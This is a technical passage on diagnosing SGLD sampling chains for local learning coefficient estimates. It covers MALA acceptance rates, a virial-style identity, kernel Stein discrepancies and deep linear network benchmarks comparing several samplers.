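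min{ 1, π(w′) q(w | w′) / [π(w) q(w′ | w)] }

and otherwise stays at w. Here q is the density of the proposed moves:

q(w′ | w) ∝ exp( −|w′ − w + (ε/2)∇U(w)|² / (2ε) )

MALA's rejections correct the error from the finite step size. Lau and colleagues compute MALA's acceptance probability at about one step in twenty along an SGLD chain, but never reject a move. They recommend choosing a step size that keeps the average probability between 0.9 and 0.95. This is stricter than the usual range for MALA itself, because SGLD has no correction. For example, *Provably Efficient Posterior Sampling for Sparse Linear Regression via Measure Decomposition* (2024) runs MALA at acceptance rates of 0.2 to 0.5.

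The instructions in the 2023 preprint by Lau and colleagues contain several slips. The acceptance ratio has π(w) and π(w′) the wrong way round, log π lacks its minus sign, and the advice to increase the step size when the acceptance rate is too low should be to decrease it.

The first version of Timaeus's devinterp uses the correct signs and a noise variance of ε. The function combines each draw's recorded mini-batch loss and gradient with the pull towards w*. It assumes one draw per step. With several steps between draws, it would pair weights from one step with gradients from another. It also leaves one entry of its results at zero and includes it in the mean, so the reported average can't exceed 0.99 with the default 100 draws.

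### What the acceptance rate measures

Let g and g′ be the gradients of U at w and w′. The logarithm of the acceptance ratio simplifies to

U(w) − U(w′) + ½(w′ − w)·(g + g′) + (ε/8)(|g|² − |g′|²)

On a parabola, all terms but the last cancel, so the rate depends only on how much the squared gradient changes in a step. In the settled toy chain on u², the average is 0.993, even though the estimate is 5.3% too high. With larger steps (a = 0.5), the average is 0.925, in the middle of the recommended range, but the estimate is 33% too high.

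Keeping the rate within a fixed target range doesn't guarantee a fixed accuracy across networks of different sizes, because small errors add up across directions. With 2,000 equally steep parabolic directions, an average rate of 0.925 corresponds to an overestimate of 1.8%, and with two million directions it corresponds to 0.18%.

Mini-batch noise also changes the acceptance rate, because the two losses come from different mini-batches and their difference contains noise from both. In the earlier example with nβ = 72,400 and batches of 500, this noise has a standard deviation of about 460 after scaling, which moves the average acceptance rate to about 0.5 regardless of step size. At nβ = 30 with batches of 1,024, the noise alone would lower a rate of 1 to about 0.95.

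Computing the losses and gradients on the full dataset removes this problem but takes a lot of compute. Checking one step in twenty of a 4,000-step chain requires 400 passes through the data. With a dataset of a million examples, that is about 100 times as many as the chain itself processes in batches of 1,024. A few dozen checks are more realistic.

The full-data version also can't detect bias from mini-batch noise in the sampler. The simplified formula contains only the two endpoints and their gradients, so it can't show whether the noise between them had the right variance. In the earlier case where mini-batch noise and finite steps inflated a direction's contribution from 0.5 to 2.39, the full-data acceptance rate would still be about 0.97. The coding error that doubles the injected noise would lower the toy chain's rate only from 0.993 to 0.986.

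A rate near 1 shows only that the steps are small relative to the curvature, so even a chain that barely moves has a rate of almost exactly 1.

### An average that should equal the number of weights

Another check has an exact target. If the draws come from the localized posterior of a network with d weights, then

average of (w − w*)·[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] = d

To derive this, take a single weight, hold the others fixed, and let x be its displacement from w*. The derivative of exp(−U) is −U′ exp(−U), so integration by parts gives

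∫ x U′(x) e^(−U) dx = −[ x e^(−U) ] + ∫ e^(−U) dx

The term in square brackets, evaluated at plus and minus infinity, is zero if the loss is bounded below, because the pull makes e^(−U) shrink much faster than x grows. Dividing by the last integral shows that the average of xU′ is 1. Averaging over the other weights and then summing over all d weights gives the result.

*TATi-Thermodynamic Analytics ToolkIt* (2019), which describes software for sampling network weights, derives the same identity without a pull, so it requires the loss to grow faster than the distance from the origin. A loss with a flat direction would violate this condition, but adding the pull supplies the necessary growth.

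Physicists know the identity as a form of the virial theorem, and Röver, von Campe and colleagues (2023), in *Partition function approach to non-Gaussian likelihoods*, proposed it as a convergence criterion for Markov chains. They also used the stronger version, which requires each weight's average to equal 1 separately. On a ring-shaped toy distribution, the averages approached their targets about as fast as the Gelman–Rubin statistic approached its own. They also applied the criteria to a model of supernova data. Both tests had only two parameters, so they give little evidence of how the check behaves with millions.

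The check is a proposal for LLC chains, and apparently no published work has used it on them yet. It is attractive mainly because it responds to errors that the acceptance rate misses. The average, Q, is 1.053 instead of 1 in the settled toy chain, and 2.1 with the doubled noise. A settled parabolic direction contributes twice as much to Q as to the LLC estimate, so mini-batch noise inflates both by the same percentage.

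### Estimating Q with mini-batches

At each selected draw, the user computes the gradient on a fresh mini-batch, takes its inner product with w − w*, multiplies the result by nβ and adds γ|w − w*|². Q is the average of these values over the draws. Using mini-batch gradients adds noise to Q but no bias, provided the choice of mini-batch is independent of the current weights.

If the sampler draws every mini-batch independently, the gradient for the next step meets this condition and requires no extra computation. Lau and colleagues instead shuffle the dataset once and divide it into fixed mini-batches. After the first pass, the current weights depend on the mini-batch that comes next, so a separately drawn mini-batch is safer.

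The gradient must also be computed at the same weights it is paired with in the inner product. In Timaeus's code, a callback runs after the update, so it receives the new weights and the gradient computed at the old ones. Because the update moved the weights against that gradient, the inner product is too low by about (ε/2)(nβ)²|g|² at a minimum, where |g|² is the average squared norm of the mini-batch gradient. For an average squared norm of 1 and the deep linear network settings (ε = 5 × 10⁻⁸, nβ = 72,400), the error is about 131.

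### How a chain with a level trace fails

For small steps, each parabolic direction contributes to Q the fraction of its stationary variance that the chain has reached. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues, the variance in a flat direction at step 4,000 is εk = 0.2, so that direction contributes γεk = 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, compared with 1 under the localized posterior.

Suppose 1,000 of a network's 2.65 million directions settle quickly and the rest are completely flat. The loss trace levels off and the LLC estimate is 500, which is correct. But over steps 2,500 to 4,000, Q is about 5,300 instead of 2,650,000, so the chain fails the check by a factor of 500.

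The failure reflects how far the chain still has to spread. Squaring the SGLD update shows that the expected change in |w − w*|² per step is

ε · [ d − Q + (ε/4)|ĝ|² ]

where |ĝ|² is the average squared norm of the complete gradient in the update, including mini-batch noise and the pull. While Q is far below d, the squared distance keeps growing by nearly εd per step. Once the distance has stopped growing, Q exceeds d by (ε/4)|ĝ|², the combined effect of finite steps and mini-batch noise. On the whole network, Q therefore adds little to a plot of the distance from w*.

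The total can also be the same whether or not the estimate of the learning coefficient is wrong, which is the problem that matters most. After 4,000 steps, Q would be about half the target both for a network with 300 fast and 300 shallow directions and for one with 300 fast and 300 flat directions. The estimate would be 159 instead of 300 for the first network, but correct at 150 for the second.

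Testing individual directions is more informative. For any unit vector v fixed in advance, the average of [v·(w − w*)][v·∇U(w)] should also be 1. A user can find a few steep directions by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the average is 1.2 in those directions after the chain has settled, their contribution to the LLC estimate is about 20% too high.

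This test needs a fair number of draws, because each product has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Eight chains with 157 effective draws each give a standard error of 0.04 for one direction, or about 0.009 for the average over twenty directions. If the gradient variance s² equals the curvature h, mini-batch noise adds a standard deviation of roughly √(nβ/m) per draw. This added standard deviation is 0.17 at nβ = 30 and m = 1,024, but at least 12 at nβ = 72,400 and m = 500.

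### Experience with Bayesian neural networks

Researchers who sample the weights of Bayesian neural networks already use a similar check. In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel and colleagues (2020) divide the average of w·∇U by d and call the result the configurational temperature, which should be 1 at the standard posterior temperature. They measure displacement from zero rather than from w*, which makes no difference under exact sampling because the average gradient is zero.

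Their sampler also has a momentum for every weight, from which they could compute a separate kinetic temperature. The exact distribution of this temperature is known, so they could count how often the kinetic temperatures of individual weight groups fell inside a 99% range. Plain SGLD has no momentum, so this second check is unavailable for LLC chains.

Wenzel and colleagues tested an image classifier and a text classifier, with and without two improvements to the sampler: a separate scale for each layer, and step sizes that periodically shrink to zero.

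| Layer scaling | Shrinking steps | Image: kinetic in range | Image: configurational | Text: kinetic in range | Text: configurational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 0.94 | 95.4% | 0.99 |
| No | Yes | 97.7% | 1.02 | 76.1% | 1.01 |
| Yes | No | 90.5% | 1.23 | 49% | 0.99 |
| No | No | 67.6% | 1.7 | 38.4% | 1.01 |

For the image classifier, the configurational temperature clearly identified the worst sampler. For the text classifier, it stayed within 2% of its target even when most kinetic temperatures were out of range. Because it averages over all the weights, errors in different parts of the network can cancel, so a value near 1 is weak evidence of correct sampling.

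Calculating each layer's temperature separately makes such cancellation less likely. *Bayesian Neural Network Priors Revisited* (2021) does this for every weight matrix and bias vector, but finds that configurational temperatures are noisier than kinetic ones and sometimes negative at low temperatures. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) predicts that simulation quality will worsen at low temperatures because errors from finite steps and mini-batches grow relative to the random part of the motion. In LLC estimation, a large nβ corresponds to a low temperature.

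*Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) applies another version of this test to molecular simulation, using the virial theorem alongside a thermometer that compares force fluctuations with average curvature. For an LLC chain, the corresponding identity is that the average of |∇U|² equals the average sum of the second derivatives of U. Flat directions have almost no effect on either side, so they would not make the check fail. But shallow directions also contribute little, so the check would miss the shortfall in the network with 300 fast and 300 shallow directions.

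### Kernel Stein discrepancies

The same integration by parts works for many other functions. If f assigns a vector to each set of weights and doesn't grow too fast, then under the localized posterior

average of [ ∇·f(w) − f(w)·∇U(w) ] = 0

where ∇·f is the sum of the derivatives of each component of f with respect to its own weight. Choosing f(w) = w − w* gives d − Q = 0. Gorham and Mackey (2015), in *Measuring Sample Quality with Stein's Method*, search a whole set of functions for the largest violation of this equation. They call that violation the Stein discrepancy.

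In *Measuring Sample Quality with Kernels* (Gorham and Mackey, 2017), the functions come from a kernel k(x, y), which measures how similar two sets of weights are. The search then has an exact solution, and no optimisation is necessary. For N draws, the squared discrepancy is the average over all N² pairs of

∇U(x)·∇U(y) k − ∇U(x)·∇_y k − ∇U(y)·∇_x k + ∇_x·∇_y k

*Adaptive MCMC via Combining Local Samplers* (2018) explains that the equation has a mean of zero under the target if, for example, the kernel is smooth and bounded, its mixed second derivatives are bounded, and the average gradient norm is finite. With a suitable kernel, the discrepancy goes to zero only if the draws approach the target. It can therefore show which of several step sizes brings a chain closest to the target, even if all the chains are biased.

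For a neural network, computing the gradients usually takes most of the compute. Eight chains with 1,500 draws each would require 12,000 full-data gradients. The pairwise sum also uses all the draws, and for a network with 2.65 million weights stored in 32-bit precision, the weights and gradients from those draws would each occupy about 127 gigabytes. Keeping only every hundredth draw makes the compute and storage manageable.

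High dimension is a harder problem. *Stein's Method Meets Computational Statistics* (2021) reports that in three or more dimensions, discrepancies based on the popular Gaussian and Matérn kernels can fail to detect that a sample is not converging, even for a normal target. In an LLC chain with Carroll and colleagues' step size, neighbouring draws are at least about 11.5 apart. A Gaussian kernel of width 1 gives such a pair a similarity of about 10⁻²⁹, so the discrepancy hardly compares different draws. A much wider kernel does compare them, but it varies so little along any one direction that an error in a few directions may be hard to detect.

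Other versions need less computation. The 2021 review describes random feature Stein discrepancies, which use randomly selected test functions instead of comparing all pairs of draws and still bound standard measures of error with high probability. *Stochastic Stein Discrepancies* (2020) covers versions that use subsets of the data. If each draw's gradient is computed on an independent, fresh mini-batch, the product of two draws' gradients is correct on average, but the product of a noisy gradient with itself is too large. A mini-batch version should therefore leave out the pairs that compare a draw with itself, or use two mini-batches for them.

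### Does a failed check mean a wrong estimate?

| Check | Cost | Errors it can detect | Why a failure may be harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| MALA acceptance | Two full-data losses and gradients per checked step | Steps too large for the steep directions | Tiny errors in many directions add up |
| Q | One inner product per draw, plus a gradient if the mini-batch must be fresh | Unfinished spreading, stationary bias, wrong noise variance | Flat directions do not affect the loss |
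| Kernel Stein discrepancy | A gradient for every draw and a comparison of all pairs | In principle, any local mismatch with the target | The mismatch may not affect the average loss |

A chain doesn't have to pass any of the three tests for its LLC estimate to be accurate. With two million parabolic directions and a = 0.02, the acceptance rate in a settled chain is about 0.63, far below the recommended range, but the estimate is only 1% too high. Q and the Stein discrepancy compare the chain with the full localized posterior. Short chains don't cover that posterior, and perhaps they shouldn't when the pull is weak.

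Passing these checks doesn't guarantee a correct estimate either. On the sloping loss from the section on traces, a perfect sampler would satisfy the identity for Q but return an estimate of −900. The slope contributes −900 to Q along its own direction and the pull contributes 901, which add up to the required 1. The checks also miss errors in the baseline loss because none of them uses it.

All three tests can also miss a separate low-loss region that the chain has never visited. The integration by parts also holds within a single region if the density at its edge is negligible, and a step inside that region can have an acceptance probability near 1.

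## Do chains that look healthy recover known values?

For most networks, nobody knows the true LLC, so nobody can confirm a chain's estimate even if the chain passes every check. Deep linear networks are an exception, because mathematicians can calculate their LLC exactly, even with millions of weights. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with nothing nonlinear in between. The whole network is therefore equivalent to a single matrix, and its minima are degenerate because many combinations of layers multiply out to the same matrix.

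### Calculating the right answer

In 2024, Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the learning coefficient of deep linear networks. For N layers of equal width H that together have to reproduce a matrix of rank r, it reduces to

λ = ½(2rH − r²) + (N + 1)/(4N) · (H − r)²

plus a remainder of at most N/16. A single layer gives H²/2, half the number of weights, as it should at a non-degenerate minimum. Two layers with one weight each and r = 0 give 1/2 including the remainder, which matches the value for u²v².

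A network with four layers of width 100 has 40,000 weights, so a non-degenerate minimum would have an LLC of 20,000. For r = 20, the formula gives 1,800 + 2,000 = 3,800.

This is the lowest LLC among the minima that compute the same matrix, so it applies only to the most degenerate ones. If three of the four layers are invertible, changing the fourth alone can change each of the 10,000 entries of the overall matrix independently, and the LLC is 10,000/2 = 5,000. A 2024 paper by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi gives the theory for these less degenerate minima.

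Earlier tests didn't make this distinction. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* picked minima at random and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's value, though it acknowledged that the LLC at those minima might differ. In the example above, a perfect estimate at the less degenerate minimum would look 32% too high.

### The benchmark

The 2026 revision of Hitchcock and Hoogland's 2025 benchmark tests "special" weights, which are the most degenerate, and "generic" weights, whose layers have randomly chosen ranks. In both cases, random invertible matrices then mix the weights within each layer without changing the LLC. Computing the LLC of generic weights requires solving a series of optimization problems, and their number grows too quickly for large networks, so only the tests on special weights extend to networks with about 100 million weights.

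The benchmark compares five samplers:

- **SGLD** is the plain version, with one step size for all weights.
- **RMSPropSGLD** divides each weight's step size by the typical size of its recent gradients.
- **AdamSGLD** does the same and also replaces the current gradient with a running average.
- **SGHMC** gives the weights momentum and slows them with friction.
- **SGNHT** also has momentum, but adjusts the friction as it runs.

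Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one chain of 50,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 45,000. They used a million training examples, batches of 500 and nβ = n/log n, and tested 100 networks per setting. In the 2025 version, a set of 100 networks took about 0.9 GPU hours at 100,000 weights and 7 GPU hours at 100 million weights, or about four minutes per chain for the largest networks.

The main score is the relative error, (λ̂ − λ)/λ, averaged over the networks and plotted against the step size. A second plot shows the share of runs that ended in NaN.

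### Accuracy across step sizes

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but this is limited evidence that the samplers are accurate. Small steps tend to give underestimates and large steps overestimates, so the average error will normally pass through zero somewhere in between. The average can also be zero because errors on different networks cancel.

With plain SGLD, a significant fraction of runs diverged at the step sizes where the average error was close to zero, so the average includes only the networks on which the sampler did not diverge. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less between networks. In the revised results, their advantage was clearer at 10 million weights than at 100 million. The comparison was less clear at 100,000 weights.

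The baseline may have contributed to the unclear result for the smallest networks. The 2025 version adds noise with a variance of 1/4 to every target output and takes the baseline from the chain's first mini-batch. For three layers of width 200 and rank 50, the LLC of the most degenerate weights is 16,250, and the baseline alone would have a random error of about 16,200. For seven layers of width 1,200 and rank 300, the baseline error would be about 7% of the LLC. These error estimates assume that the code follows the printed formula. The paper's proof uses targets without noise, which would eliminate the baseline error.

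### Special and generic weights

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared special and generic weights in networks small enough that the true local learning coefficient can be calculated for both. They used the step size that gave each sampler its best average accuracy, which was the same for both kinds of weights except with SGHMC.

| Sampler | Special weights (most degenerate) | Generic weights (less degenerate) |
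|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Too low, with more variation | Accurate, similar to SGHMC and SGNHT |
| RMSPropSGLD | At most slightly too high, with more variation | Consistently too high |
| AdamSGLD | At most slightly too high, with more variation | Consistently too high |
| SGHMC | Similar accuracy to generic, with more variation | Accurate |
| SGNHT | Similar accuracy to generic, with more variation | Accurate |

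SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall in these smaller networks. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better than them on special weights in much larger networks. Nobody knows whether the same is true on generic weights, because the exact values are too hard to compute at that size.

Aoyagi's formula may explain why plain SGLD underestimates the LLC of special weights. In the network with four layers of width 100, 1,800 of the LLC of 3,800 comes from 3,600 directions in which the loss is curved. The other 2,000 comes from directions flat to second order, where the loss bends upwards only farther out. A chain that has settled in the curved directions but hasn't moved far enough in the flat ones would give an estimate closer to 1,800. When three layers are invertible, the whole LLC of 5,000 comes from curved directions, so the problem doesn't arise.

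The steepest directions limit the benefit of larger steps. In the benchmark, raising SGLD's step size on special weights barely improved accuracy and caused more numerical failures.

The same limit affects larger networks. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* reduced the step size from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for its smallest networks (about 1,000 weights) to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for its largest (about 100 million), but increased the number of steps only from 10,000 to 50,000. By the random-walk calculation, a chain would travel about 0.07 along a flat direction in the smallest networks and 0.03 in the largest.

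Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for why RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimate the LLC of generic weights. One possible explanation is that both samplers change their step sizes as they move. Exact sampling with position-dependent step sizes requires an extra correction term, which the published algorithms omit. Running the same chains with step sizes frozen after burn-in would test this.

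### Ranking networks

Studies that compare networks or checkpoints need the right order of estimates more than exact values. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore measured each sampler's order preservation rate, the share of all pairs of networks whose estimates are in the right order (50% for random guessing).

For the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD ranked more pairs correctly than the other samplers over a wider range of step sizes. Both ranked networks well at some step sizes that were too small for accurate estimates. This makes sense because a sampler that estimates half of the true LLC for every network still ranks the networks correctly.

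A similar pattern appears in a training experiment from *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. When deep linear networks start from small weights, the rank of the matrix they compute rises in stages, and the learning coefficient should rise with it. The estimates rose each time the training loss dropped, even though the chains had only 100 steps, which may well have been too few for accurate values. At each checkpoint, the estimator used the network's own outputs as targets, so every checkpoint counted as a minimum. Estimates based on the real training data would not have this advantage.

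Ranking randomly generated networks is also easier than ranking two checkpoints. Widths in the benchmark's 10-million class ranged from 500 to 2,000 in the 2025 version, so the true LLCs can differ several-fold. With independent random errors of 20%, a sampler would correctly rank networks with LLCs of 100 and 200 about 99% of the time, but networks with LLCs of 100 and 105 only about 57% of the time. Errors shared by both estimates would make the comparison easier, but the benchmark doesn't measure them.

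### Visible and silent failure

If the step size is too large, RMSPropSGLD's loss trace shows large spikes, and its estimates can be orders of magnitude above d/2, the maximum LLC for a network with d weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland count this as an advantage because users can notice the failure without knowing the true LLC. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces show no obvious sign of the problem.

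An estimate above d/2 at a true minimum must be wrong, whichever sampler produced it. Checking this requires no extra sampling, but d/2 is often far above the true value. In the example with an LLC of 3,800, d/2 is 20,000, so an estimate five times too high would pass the check.

Spikes in RMSPropSGLD's trace also reveal only step sizes that are much too large. It overestimated on generic weights even at its best step size, so a trace without spikes doesn't rule out overestimates. Plain SGLD underestimates on special weights, and a larger step size doesn't fix this. Hitchcock and Hoogland could choose the best step size for each sampler because they knew the true values. People working with networks whose true values are unknown can't do this, and may get larger errors.

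None of this directly tests whether the checks in the previous sections can identify wrong estimates. To find out, researchers would have to run several chains on each network, compute R-hat, the drift and the acceptance rate, and see which predict the error. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* comes closest, as it plots acceptance rates and relative errors for its deep linear networks. Some of the acceptance rates are very low, but the plots are separate, so readers can't tell whether the runs with those rates also had the largest errors.

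### An attention head with no known answer

Hitchcock and Hoogland also compared SGLD and RMSPropSGLD on a small language model, a four-layer attention-only transformer. They estimated the LLC of one attention head at checkpoints throughout training, varying only that head's weights. The head has about 33,000 weights, so its LLC can't exceed about 16,400.

In a test of four step sizes from 0.0001 to 0.003, RMSPropSGLD gave more consistent curves over training than plain SGLD, and its loss traces had fewer spikes. It returned NaN when the step size was too large. Plain SGLD's estimates depended more on the step size.

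The experiment can't show which sampler was more accurate, because the head's true LLC is unknown. RMSPropSGLD was also stable on generic deep linear networks, where its estimates were consistently wrong. The stability comparison isn't entirely fair, because the same four nominal step sizes produce different actual steps in the two samplers. Plain SGLD might be just as consistent over a lower range.

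### Comparing SGLD with slower samplers

When a nonlinear network's true local learning coefficient is unknown, SGLD estimates can be checked against those from a more exact sampler. In 2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compared SGLD with batches of 32 to MALA on the full dataset, using a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units and roughly 800 weights. The estimates agreed closely for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD needed far less computation on the larger ones.

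This was useful early evidence that SGLD can work on a nonlinear network, but the test was easy because both samplers started at the same w* and used the same nominal step size of 10⁻⁵. MALA's rejections remove the bias from finite steps, but they don't make a chain spread out faster. If both chains were too short, both could give the same underestimate.

The test also had almost no mini-batch noise in the gradients near w*. The training targets were the network's own outputs without added noise, so every example's gradient at w* was zero. With noisy targets, a well-specified model and 100,000 examples, the earlier formula implies that mini-batch noise would cause about 270 times as much bias as the finite steps. The paper also used noise-free targets for its deep linear networks, so its good results don't show that SGLD would be accurate when the network can't fit its data exactly.

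In a newer project, *lambda_hat*, the GitHub user danmackinlay aims to use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) as the reference. HMC gives the weights momentum, follows their path for many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the endpoint. Danmackinlay applies HMC to networks of up to about 100,000 weights, treats its result as the "true" LLC, and expects it to become impractical for larger networks or datasets. The software can run HMC and SGLD on the same network, but its documentation gives no results, and apparently nobody has published a comparison made with it.

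HMC estimates the average under the localized posterior at the chosen nβ and γ, while Aoyagi's formula for deep linear networks gives the coefficient that this average should approach with unlimited data. In Cai's u²v² example, the average was 0.43 and the coefficient was 0.5. HMC is therefore the better reference for checking whether an SGLD chain samples its intended distribution, provided the HMC chains have settled.

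SGLD's estimate of the LLC isn't always the worse one when it disagrees with HMC's. If the pull towards w* is weak, HMC may reach minima that have a lower coefficient and that a short SGLD chain never reaches, as in the earlier example of u²v⁴.

### What carries over to nonlinear networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland caution that deep linear networks are only one class of degenerate models and may not have every kind of degeneracy found elsewhere. A ReLU unit that is active on all of the data behaves linearly, so layers of such units have the same degeneracies as a deep linear network. Other degeneracies depend on the nonlinearity. For example, the incoming weights of a dead ReLU can change without affecting the loss, but only until they activate the unit. The loss could change suddenly if a chain crossed that boundary, which can't happen in a linear network.

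The starting point also differs, because the benchmark starts its chains at weights known to compute the right function. In another test, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* trained deep linear networks for 50,000 steps before estimating. The estimates remained accurate, but those networks could fit their noise-free data exactly. Neither test measures the effect of a slope in the loss at w*, which a language model's checkpoint usually has.

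Some properties of the LLC can be tested without knowing its value. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights and biases by a positive number and dividing the next layer's weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged, and the LLC should stay the same too. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* varied this number over eight orders of magnitude and got the same estimates, apart from random error. However, it set the step sizes by hand to compensate for the rescaling. If they compensate exactly, the loss gradient and the noise move the rescaled network along the same path as the original, so agreement is almost guaranteed. The test would be harder for a sampler that adapts its own step sizes.

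The ways the benchmark's samplers fail are more likely to carry over to other kinds of network than its settings or error sizes. A step size that works for a linear network may be too large for a transformer of the same size, because the largest usable step size depends on curvature. Even among linear networks of similar size, the same step size gave widely different acceptance rates. In 2024, *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* reported that nobody had calculated the exact learning coefficient of a deep nonlinear network, and that checking the estimator's accuracy for such networks would require substantial new mathematics.
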